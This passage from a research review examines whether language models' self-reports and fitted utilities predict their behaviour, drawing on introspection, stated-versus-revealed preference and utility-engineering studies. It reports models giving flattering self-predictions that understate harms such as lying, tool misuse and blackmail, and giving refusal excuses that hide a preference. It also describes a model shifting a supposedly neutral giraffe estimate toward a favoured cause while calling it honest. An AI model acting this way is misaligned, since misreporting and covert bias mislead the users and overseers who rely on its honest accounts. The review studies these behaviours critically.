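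The use of fictional characters makes it more likely that the models were recalling a stored fact. They reported the weights they used when imagining they were Macbeth, and they may have learned about Macbeth much as they would learn about anyone else. Wang and colleagues describe earlier research in which models fine-tuned on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed numerical function could then describe the function in words. That isn't self-knowledge, and working out Macbeth's weights from 50 of his choices is a similar task. It would be useful to test whether the models do any worse when asked what Macbeth prefers, without imagining they are him.

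This explanation doesn't work as well for Binder and colleagues' models. Training could hardly have stored the second letter of every answer a model might give, and when a model's behaviour changed, its predictions changed to match. Plunkett and colleagues could run a similar test by retraining a model to give Macbeth new preferences and checking whether its reports change too. That wouldn't settle the matter, because the retraining might also replace the stored fact. Morris and Plunkett conclude that a convincing test needs an intervention that changes the preference but couldn't plausibly produce an accurate report except through that change.

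A modeller who only wants to know a model's preferences can rely on a stored fact about them while it stays true, but it may go out of date. New instructions could change the model's choices without changing its self-reports, and Morris and Plunkett point out that training can't store a fact for every situation the model will encounter.

Even if the models weren't drawing on a stored fact, Plunkett and colleagues' result would establish privileged access only in a limited sense. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in this field, but they note that an outsider who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The models had information that the question alone didn't reveal, but an observer could have recovered it from enough of their choices.

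### Results from newer models

Plunkett and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models might report their preferences more or less accurately. Later experiments have mostly used open models small enough for researchers to fine-tune and inspect, so they don't show how today's largest models would do.

In the closest replication, Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports of implanted weights in newer open models. With ordinary fine-tuning, though, they found them only in the largest they tried, and in one case accurate reports appeared only late in training, well after the choices had come to follow the weights. This counts against the idea that a model that has learned to make the choices will automatically simulate them when asked for its weights, though it might still learn to do so with further training.

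Results for broad tendencies are mixed. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the basic finding. Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt could report having a trigger, but Wang and colleagues had less success with this variant. Gemma 3 12B learned the behaviour almost perfectly but became worse at reporting it.

There is also some doubt about models' advantage in predicting themselves. In a 2025 study of judgements about language by Song and colleagues, cited by Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained why a model's reports matched its own behaviour better than another model's. Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies, or different generations from one company, so they might have found a smaller gap between more closely related models.

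Training in self-report may not transfer as widely as the results for Jean Valjean's cereal suggest. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an add-on meant to make a new model describe its own hidden behaviour. Other researchers had trained the add-on on many models with known implanted behaviours. On versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different hidden behaviours, its success rate ranged from 100% to zero. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of the time the model described a behaviour it didn't have.

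## Comparisons of what existing models say and what they do

Nobody picks the preferences of an ordinary released model, so researchers have no target weights to check its self-reports against and can only compare what it says with what it does. Most ask the model about a preference in general terms, then put it in a situation where that preference should decide its answer.

### General principles and particular cases

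Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other topics, with several concrete cases for each. They asked the models each general question in ten wordings and took the share of answers that favoured a principle as the stated preference. They took the share of concrete choices that fitted the same principle as the revealed preference. The difference between the two shares, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It varied a lot by topic. On reciprocity it was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini, while on moral dilemmas it was larger for Gemini.

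These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers designed the cases to find the point at which a model abandons its principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. When it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it swerved into one bystander but refused to swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation. But the model had only agreed to trade one life for five, and someone who thinks only a very large benefit can justify killing could consistently give all three answers. Adding more cases with two bystanders would widen the measured gap even if the model stayed the same.

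Some of the general questions weren't about the model's own preferences. One asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and GPT-4.1 said yes. The concrete cases then told the model that it was Peter or Kate, attractive and earning $80,000 a year, and offered a choice between a very attractive person on $70,000 and an average-looking one on $90,000. It chose looks for Peter and money for Kate. A claim about people in general doesn't conflict with a guess about Kate. The model's explanation is more revealing, because it justified Kate's choice by compatibility and long-term stability and never mentioned her sex, the only thing that distinguished her from Peter. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise gave a sensible reason in place of the real cause.

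Gu and colleagues also report KL divergence, which gives more weight to a shift when the general answers were nearly unanimous. GPT-4.1 scored 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they conclude that context changes GPT's internal principles more deeply. But both of their measures are calculated from the same answer frequencies, so neither measures what happens inside the model.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson found a clearer conflict in eight models available in mid-2024. When asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100, all eight gave human experts a higher average than algorithms. The researchers then showed them ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. When the predictions were about students' results or criminals' reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm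 about 70% of the time, though it had the better record in only half of the trials. A model that trusts experts more could still bet on an algorithm with a better record, but that would not explain betting on algorithms in more than half of the trials.

### Self-rated traits and the advice models give

A fairer comparison would use the same content to test what models say and what they do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as claims about giving advice. For example, a statement about seeing things from the other person's side when upset became a recommendation that people do so. From 155 of these statements they made 2,262 everyday dilemmas in which a user asks for advice and has two options,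 one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. They kept a dilemma only if three human checkers agreed that it tested the statement. Then 25 models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7 and answered each dilemma 20 times.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human judges agreed, because a model's choice is weak evidence of its own tendencies when one option is plainly better.

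The midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to half of a set of dilemmas, however. If the dilemmas make acting on impulse attractive enough, even a cautious adviser will recommend it more than half the time. Comparing rankings avoids this problem, but the self-reports still matched the advice poorly. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than other models often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with more advice in line with it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues take the negative trends as a sign that the self-reports don't predict the advice, and they advise against concluding that models do the opposite of what they say.

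### Topics models name and topics they choose

Other researchers have found more agreement. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 300 times each what they would like to talk about. They then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

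When the models could explore freely, 55% of the letters Claude Sonnet 4 read were about its favourite topics. The share was 42% for Claude Opus 4 and 26% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, hardly more than the 25% expected from choosing rooms at random. The researchers then charged 20 coins to enter the favourite room and only 2 to enter the room with criticism. Opus 4's share fell to 36% and Sonnet 4's to 28%. In another version, the models earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters about its favourite topics than letters of criticism, but Sonnet 4 read nearly twice as many letters of criticism as letters about its favourite topics, and Sonnet 3.7 more than twice as many.

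Tagliabue and Dung argue that such large price differences should have reduced visits to the favourite room almost to zero, so the remaining visits suggest a strong preference. I don't think the prices support that interpretation. The coins bought only entry. When models had to pay, each started with 200 coins, and one payment let it stay and read as many letters as it liked. They acknowledge that they don't know what the coins meant to the models, and that a model could collect coins without reading anything. In some sessions models did this by going in and out of the highest-paying room. A model that collects useless coins may be following a habit of maximising scores, in which case its behaviour tells us little about how much it values a topic.

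The same researchers gave the models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire (total scores range from 42 to 294) and added irrelevant instructions to test whether the answers would change. Opus 4 averaged 178 on the plain questionnaire and 204 when it had to put each answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 when it had to rate an unrelated conversation for newspaper publication before answering. Within each version, the answers were still consistent with each other, even though each item came in a separate conversation and half of the items were worded in reverse. A modeller who used only one version would have found a coherent self-report and had no reason to suspect that a trivial change would alter it.

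### Answers of "equal" and "it depends"

Gu and colleagues planned to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their comparison, but dropped it because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though they had asked for a yes or a no. Taubenfeld and colleagues told their models to recommend exactly one option, because otherwise most models said that both were possible. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much such decisions about neutral answers matter.

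They compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values should generally take priority and counted how often each value won. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas from a collection by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, in which an AI system must choose between two actions that different values support. Each choice counted as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other. The researchers turned these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

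In the forced-choice version, a model had to pick one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer "equal" or "it depends", and the researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings. The last column of the table shows whether words and choices matched more closely in more capable models. Capability was measured by the research organisation Epoch AI's index of performance on many tests.

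| Stated values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Its correlation with capability, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

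A researcher who used only the top row could report a large gap between Llama's words and its choices, while one who used only the middle row could report that its words predict its choices rather well. The middle row also suggests that more capable models follow their stated values more closely, but the other two rows show no sign of this. Even in the middle row, the ordinary correlation, which uses the actual numbers instead of ranks, was weaker, at 0.42, and could easily be due to chance.

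The top and middle rows differ because a forced choice can record a preference that the model doesn't have. If a model ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect, something else has to decide the second choice, perhaps that one of the two words is more common in its training text. Mahajan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which would cancel out a habit of picking the first option but not a habit of picking the more familiar word. They also set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a model that leans towards privacy by 51% to 49% chooses it on every repetition, just as it would if it leaned by 99% to 1%. Privacy then goes above respect in the stated ranking, and if the dilemmas lead the model to choose respect instead, the comparison shows a difference between what the model says and what it does, even though it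 has no preference between the two.

When the models could give neutral answers about values in the abstract, they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. So for every model, probably about half or more of the forced answers concerned pairs that it would have declined to rank.

The near-zero correlations in the bottom row don't show that models act against their values. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" to about 70% of them. That leaves few decisions for ranking 16 values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case.

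Allowing neutral answers also has a drawback, because a model may say "it depends" to avoid controversy while having a definite preference. Gu and colleagues suspect this of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took sides in their concrete cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues also noticed that models giving non-committal replies often had an inclination that a user could bring out. A sensible procedure would be to allow a neutral answer first and then force a choice in several wordings. The model probably had an unstated preference if its forced answer stays the same across wordings, and probably had none if the answer changes. Repeating one wording is not enough, because consistent answers could reflect either a firm preference or a fixed reaction to the text. In the advice experiment, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, even on dilemmas that divided people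 evenly.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by writing each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. A few small models improved modestly, but many others got worse, as the Claude models consistently did. The researchers suggest that a list of values can't override habits from training and may interfere with the model's decisions. The length of the list also seems to matter. In earlier work they cite, Andy Liu and colleagues found that similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

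The design of the instructions may also have lowered the correlation. The ranking came only from the comparisons that a model was willing to decide, but the instructions presented it as a strict order from 1 to 16, even to a model that had answered "it depends" most of the time. The instructions also told the model to compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, whereas the scoring credits every value on the chosen side. If truthfulness is ranked first, creativity is ranked last and the two often support the same action, a model that follows the instructions will keep choosing the side with truthfulness, and creativity will often be credited too. Complete obedience would therefore not guarantee a correlation of 1.

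### Whether a self-report is specific to the model

Even with a good protocol, agreement between words and behaviour doesn't prove self-knowledge. Language models have similar training and learn from similar text, so they behave alike in many ways. A model can therefore describe itself correctly by describing AI models in general. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by implanting random weights, but the tendencies of a released model aren't random. In the experiment with rooms, for example, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both named consciousness and understanding among their favourite topics, so either model's list might have predicted the other's visits just as well.

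Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, built their experiment around this problem. They measured how models behave in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. The evaluations covered:

- discrimination between people applying for such things as loans and jobs
- misuse of tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
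- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die
- breaking company rules as an airline's customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to objections, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer in that subject. The researchers asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did in this test by predicting 0% throughout.

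The researchers then changed the subject of the question from "you" to "capable AI agents in general" and kept everything else the same. They also checked how well other models' answers and behaviour each predicted the results. The table gives average correlations over all the models and evaluations they could score.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
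|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own past rates | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's own past rates | A different model acting as analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
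| The exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| None | Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's self-reports are almost useless when it is given only a description. Showing it the exact items raises the correlation to 0.24, but the extra accuracy comes from reading the items, not from self-knowledge. The model does just as well when the question isn't about itself (0.28, a difference within the range of chance). Past rates also help, but they help an outside analyst more than the model they describe.

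Averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors, which helps explain the figure of 0.35 for other models' answers. The model's own prediction wasn't averaged in this way. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by matching each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If models had much privileged access, the first correlation should be clearly higher.

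The raw correlation between a model's predicted and actual exam accuracy can be misleading as evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can predict that it will do worse in a hard subject without knowing anything about itself. When models could see the exact items, their predictions of their own accuracy by subject had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual accuracy. The average accuracy of other models had a correlation of 0.83 with it, because all the models find roughly the same subjects hard.

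The self-predictions may still contain some information specific to the model. After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, the self-predictions made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates, mostly from the tests of discrimination and of giving in to objections. The researchers warn that the correlation could also come from the model understanding the items in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture.

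### The flattering shift

Models consistently made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given the same description for both predictions, and 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving smaller numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

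The shift of 0.15 is the difference between two predictions. Self-reports differed from actual behaviour by more, understating it by an average of 0.19 across the evaluations and by 0.42 for tool misuse.

To test whether the models know how they behave but won't admit it, the researchers used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without requiring the model to admit to it. Across the six smaller models and four evaluations, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates. This suggests that ignorance is more of a problem than reluctance, though the researchers concede that they can't fully separate the two.

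They recommend asking about a generic AI agent instead of the model itself, preferably with the exact items, because this removes much of the flattery without reducing accuracy. The answer can serve as a rough forecast, but it can't help someone choose between two models, because the question isn't about either of them.

### How far the negative result reaches

Many of the measured rates are noisy. The researchers used 20 exam questions per subject, so a model with a true rate of 30% could easily come out at 20% or 40%. They estimated how well a perfect predictor could do despite this noise, and the self-predictions with exact items typically reached about 27% of that limit. They also left out six combinations of model and evaluation whose rates were too unreliable. Noise lowers all the correlations, but it can't explain why asking about AI agents in general predicts behaviour as well as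 asking about the model.

They had to leave out another nine combinations because the model never misbehaved in any condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in the scenarios about blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. If such a model predicts that it would never take the harmful action, it is right, but a correlation can't measure that accuracy. The prediction is still poor evidence of how a model will behave, because the models that did take harmful actions in these scenarios also predicted rates close to 0% for themselves.

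The correlations also don't show whether a model knows how it compares with others. A model might know that it gives in to users more than most models do without knowing on which subjects it does so. Taubenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence on this comparison. They found that models' self-ratings often failed to match their rank among the 25 models, but they covered only four personality traits in one kind of advice.

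The twelve entries cover only nine models, because the researchers counted Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They calculated the confidence intervals as if these paired entries were separate evidence, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Self-reports from the three larger models were only 0.02 more accurate than those from the six smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the results don't rule out a real improvement with scale.

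The pool also affects the estimate of how much there was for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar calculate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{pool}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where *r<sub>pool</sub>* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise allows. If *r<sub>pool</sub>* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 21%. For exam accuracy it was only about 4%, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added almost nothing there. The share was largest for discrimination and the two airline measures, and reached about 97% on the airline rules.

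The test is weakest on these three evaluations, which ought to be the best places to look for self-knowledge. The researchers had to drop five of the twelve entries from the discrimination test because the rates were too noisy. The airline measures have only seven conditions each, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers will have a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, more than a third of the time.

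The airline predictions were also harder to make. In the exam questions, the model is given everything that defines the condition. In the airline tasks it is given only the opening, while the measured behaviour comes from a conversation of up to 40 steps in which a simulated customer keeps demanding something that the rules forbid. To predict its rate, the model has to predict both what the customer will say and how it will respond itself. A person who knows that she gives in to the third angry request could fail the same test if she could not tell whether there would be a third.

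## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in other tasks

A fitted model can reproduce an agent's choices and still fail to predict anything else the agent does. A modeller who has watched a tenant choose between a hundred pairs of flats may be able to predict which flat she will pick next, but not whether she will keep ringing a landlord who never answers or how carefully she will write her application. Similarly, the utilities fitted to a language model's choices may not predict its advice, its refusals or the quality of its work.

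### Utilities for parrots and property rights

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had the models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They put each pair to a model 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. An adaptive procedure selected the pairs, by default using about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

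Parrots and property rights have no attributes in common, so the weights of the flats example won't work here. Instead, each outcome gets its own utility in a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. As in the logit model, utility varies at random from one choice to the next, but here it follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

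$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so that Φ(0) is 50%.

Suppose receiving $5,000 has a mean utility of 1.0, the parrot has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The predicted probability of choosing the money is then Φ(0.6/√(0.5 + 0.5)) = Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both variances are 0.08 instead, the probability is Φ(0.6/√(0.08 + 0.08)) = Φ(1.5), or 93%. Variance affects how consistently the model chooses the money, but the outcome with the higher mean is always the more likely choice.

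Mazeika and colleagues held back some pairs of outcomes from the fitting and checked whether the outcome that the model usually chose had the higher fitted utility. It did for 92.0% of GPT-4o's pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between fit and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

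Mazeika and colleagues' choice data only partly support their conclusion that language models have developed value systems that guide their actions. A program that ranks cities by population also gives transitive, predictable answers, though it has no preferences. Forced choices can also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have, as the experiments with neutral answers suggested.

Choosing between described outcomes falls between stating a preference and acting on one. The model has to give up one thing for another, which it doesn't have to do when it rates its own values. But its answer has no consequences, so a model that picks $5,000 receives nothing. These choices don't count as revealed preferences under Wang and colleagues' strict standard.

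### A preferred outcome as the prize

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

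Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because the models almost always preferred to save more lives within any one group. In the religion domain, every model's three favourite outcomes each saved 1,000 people, and its three least favourite each saved one. The fit is therefore less impressive, but the next step is a fairer test because the better prize is often better by almost anyone's standards.

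The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote two versions, under prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two versions in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

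Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether other changes to the prompt would affect quality:

| Text | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked prize | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Added instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
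| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The higher-ranked prize made no reliable difference to the quality of the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but an instruction to try hard improved it in 25 of them. This suggests that the models could write better than they did for a preferred prize, and that the judges could detect the improvement.

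The judges tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison, and the percentages leave ties out. The effect is still small when ties are counted. The high-ranked prize won 51.2% of the 3,865 decided pairs, which is a lead of about 1% of all pairs.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too similar. If they were, the preferred prize should have won more often in pairs with a larger utility gap. Its odds of winning rose by only 3% for each unit of utility, with an interval from −7% to 14%. This doesn't rule out a larger effect, because the gaps ranged from about 0.3 to 4.2 units, and an increase of 14% per unit would raise an even chance to about 62% across that range. But models did no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either. On a set of programming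 problems, they solved 57.7% for a high-ranked prize, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% for none.

The comparison with the instruction to try hard shows that quality can vary, but a model that obeys an instruction isn't necessarily responding to an incentive. The instruction also made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. It may have changed the model's idea of what text the user wanted rather than how hard it tried. The harmful prizes are more informative, because they appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones and made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before judging, but a model could still have complied half-heartedly because its training discourages it from helping with such causes.

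### Advice, refusals and persistence

Models' other behaviour follows the rankings fitted to their choices. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 entities that might receive donations, and built a ranking from its choices. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the one built from the pairwise choices.

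They then asked the models, in separate conversations, which of two entities a user should donate to. The advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This is limited evidence of transfer, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. They also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

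Refusals are a better test because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused to give donation advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But low rankings and refusals could have a common cause, since a model may both rank a controversial entity low and avoid discussing it.

Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred. One of these had a correlation of 0.64 between preference and accuracy, yet its accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation is high because each entity's score averages thousands of answers, which reduces the noise enough for even a tiny difference to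 show. A third model tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, no model did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite, but the researchers ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

The explanations for refusing sometimes concealed the preference. When the money would go to an entity it ranked low, one model was more likely to object that answering the reading questions would be cheating. That objection applied equally to every entity, so it couldn't explain the difference.

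Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found signs that preferences can affect effort too. In an experiment they call exploratory, they told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. They separately asked the models to rate how much they would like a donation to that recipient. The correlation between these ratings and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, chance could explain the two lower figures. A model might also give up sooner on a payment that looks suspicious, whatever it thinks of the recipient.

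Their main experiments show that preferences can influence answers that are supposed to be neutral. In one, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that benefited the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate several times until it reached 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. In another experiment, a group of friends asked for a random choice between two outings. GPT-5.5 more often picked the outings it liked more, with a correlation of about 0.8, although its ratings of what would be good for the friends predicted its picks almost as well.

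### Whether the utilities survive a change of menu

Utilities can also fail to carry over because they change with the way the options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests this in the simplest setting, where twelve models choose between investments described by expected return μ and standard deviation σ. It assumes the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

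in which a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while the other has 12% and 20%. The second portfolio has the advantage in return, 0.07, but its risk term is larger by 0.0419. A model with β above 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67, therefore chooses the first. All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees.

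The models were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent in several respects. They preferred a higher return with less risk, they ranked portfolios without cycles, and their preferences shifted smoothly as one portfolio gradually changed into another. They were much worse at ignoring irrelevant features of the menu. One test offered the same portfolio as both A and B, so a model should choose each equally often. If it chooses A 70% of the time, its score is 1 − (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.6 out of 1.

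Another test added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, A and B. This shouldn't affect the odds between A and B, but it often did. For example, if a model scores A 2 points above B before the third portfolio appears and 1 point above B afterwards, A's share of the choices between them falls from 88% to 73%. If the original gap had been small, the same shift could have reversed the preference.

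This matters for the writing experiment because how hard an agent should work for a prize depends on how much it wants the prize, not just on which prize it prefers. If a third investment can change the strength of a preference, an essay competition might change it more. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities could have ranked the prizes correctly but misstated their value in the competition. The investment study makes no claim beyond its own setting, and notes that people's attitudes to risk also vary between domains.

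Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They did this with 15 standard tests and, separately, with three games in which private and shared interests conflict, such as one where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the language models played, but a behavioural model fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others.

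A fitted utility can carry over to a new task, at least when the tasks are similar. It isn't clear how much of this comes from preferences, because the fitted models also allow for habits, such as repeating the last move or planning only one step ahead, which could carry over between games on their own. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 24 personas with different priorities, so the preferences they recovered came partly from instructions.

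### Why a preferred prize might not improve the writing

Suppose that extra care raises a text's chance of winning by Δp, and that the model thinks the sponsor will pay with probability *q*. The better prize then adds this much to the expected benefit of taking care:

$$\Delta p \times q \times (u_{high} - u_{low}).$$

If taking care adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, the model assigns a 5% chance to the sponsor paying, and the prizes differ by 2 units, the extra benefit of taking care for the preferred prize is only 0.01 units. The model's writing could therefore be the same for both prizes even if it strongly preferred one.

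Disbelief is a serious possibility, because few people would believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins a competition. Zhou and Ackerman did not report asking the models whether they believed it. They also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model might take as a reason to ignore the prize. Harmful prizes lowered quality under similar instructions, but models could have a trained reaction to harmful content without believing the sponsor is real. The giraffe experiment is better evidence against general disbelief, since models changed their estimates for a donation they couldn't check, although its small bet between friends is much easier to believe in than a sponsor who saves 1,000 lives.

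Alternatively, the utilities may describe only how a model answers questions about which outcome it prefers. A behaviourist about preference would not call that a failure, because to a behaviourist the utilities only summarise choices. But it would severely limit their use in predicting other behaviour. The writing results and the failure of standard tests to predict play support this explanation. The refusals count against it, and so do the repeated payments if that result holds up.

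The remaining explanation is that models have preferences but don't adjust the quality of their work to serve them. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may lead models to perform well whoever benefits. They also consider that the preferences may be shallow associations from training data, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect performance. The difference matters for safety because preferences that helpfulness training suppresses could reappear where that training has less influence.

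The existing results fit this third explanation best. Preferences show up in a model's decisions, such as which charity to recommend, whether to refuse, whether to retry a payment or which side of a threshold to land on. They have little or no measurable effect on how well it writes or answers questions. But this pattern comes from a few experiments on different models, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

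If the pattern holds, the conclusion that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern is true only in a narrow sense. A model that writes equally good essays for every cause could still give biased advice or help some users less often than others.

### Separating the explanations

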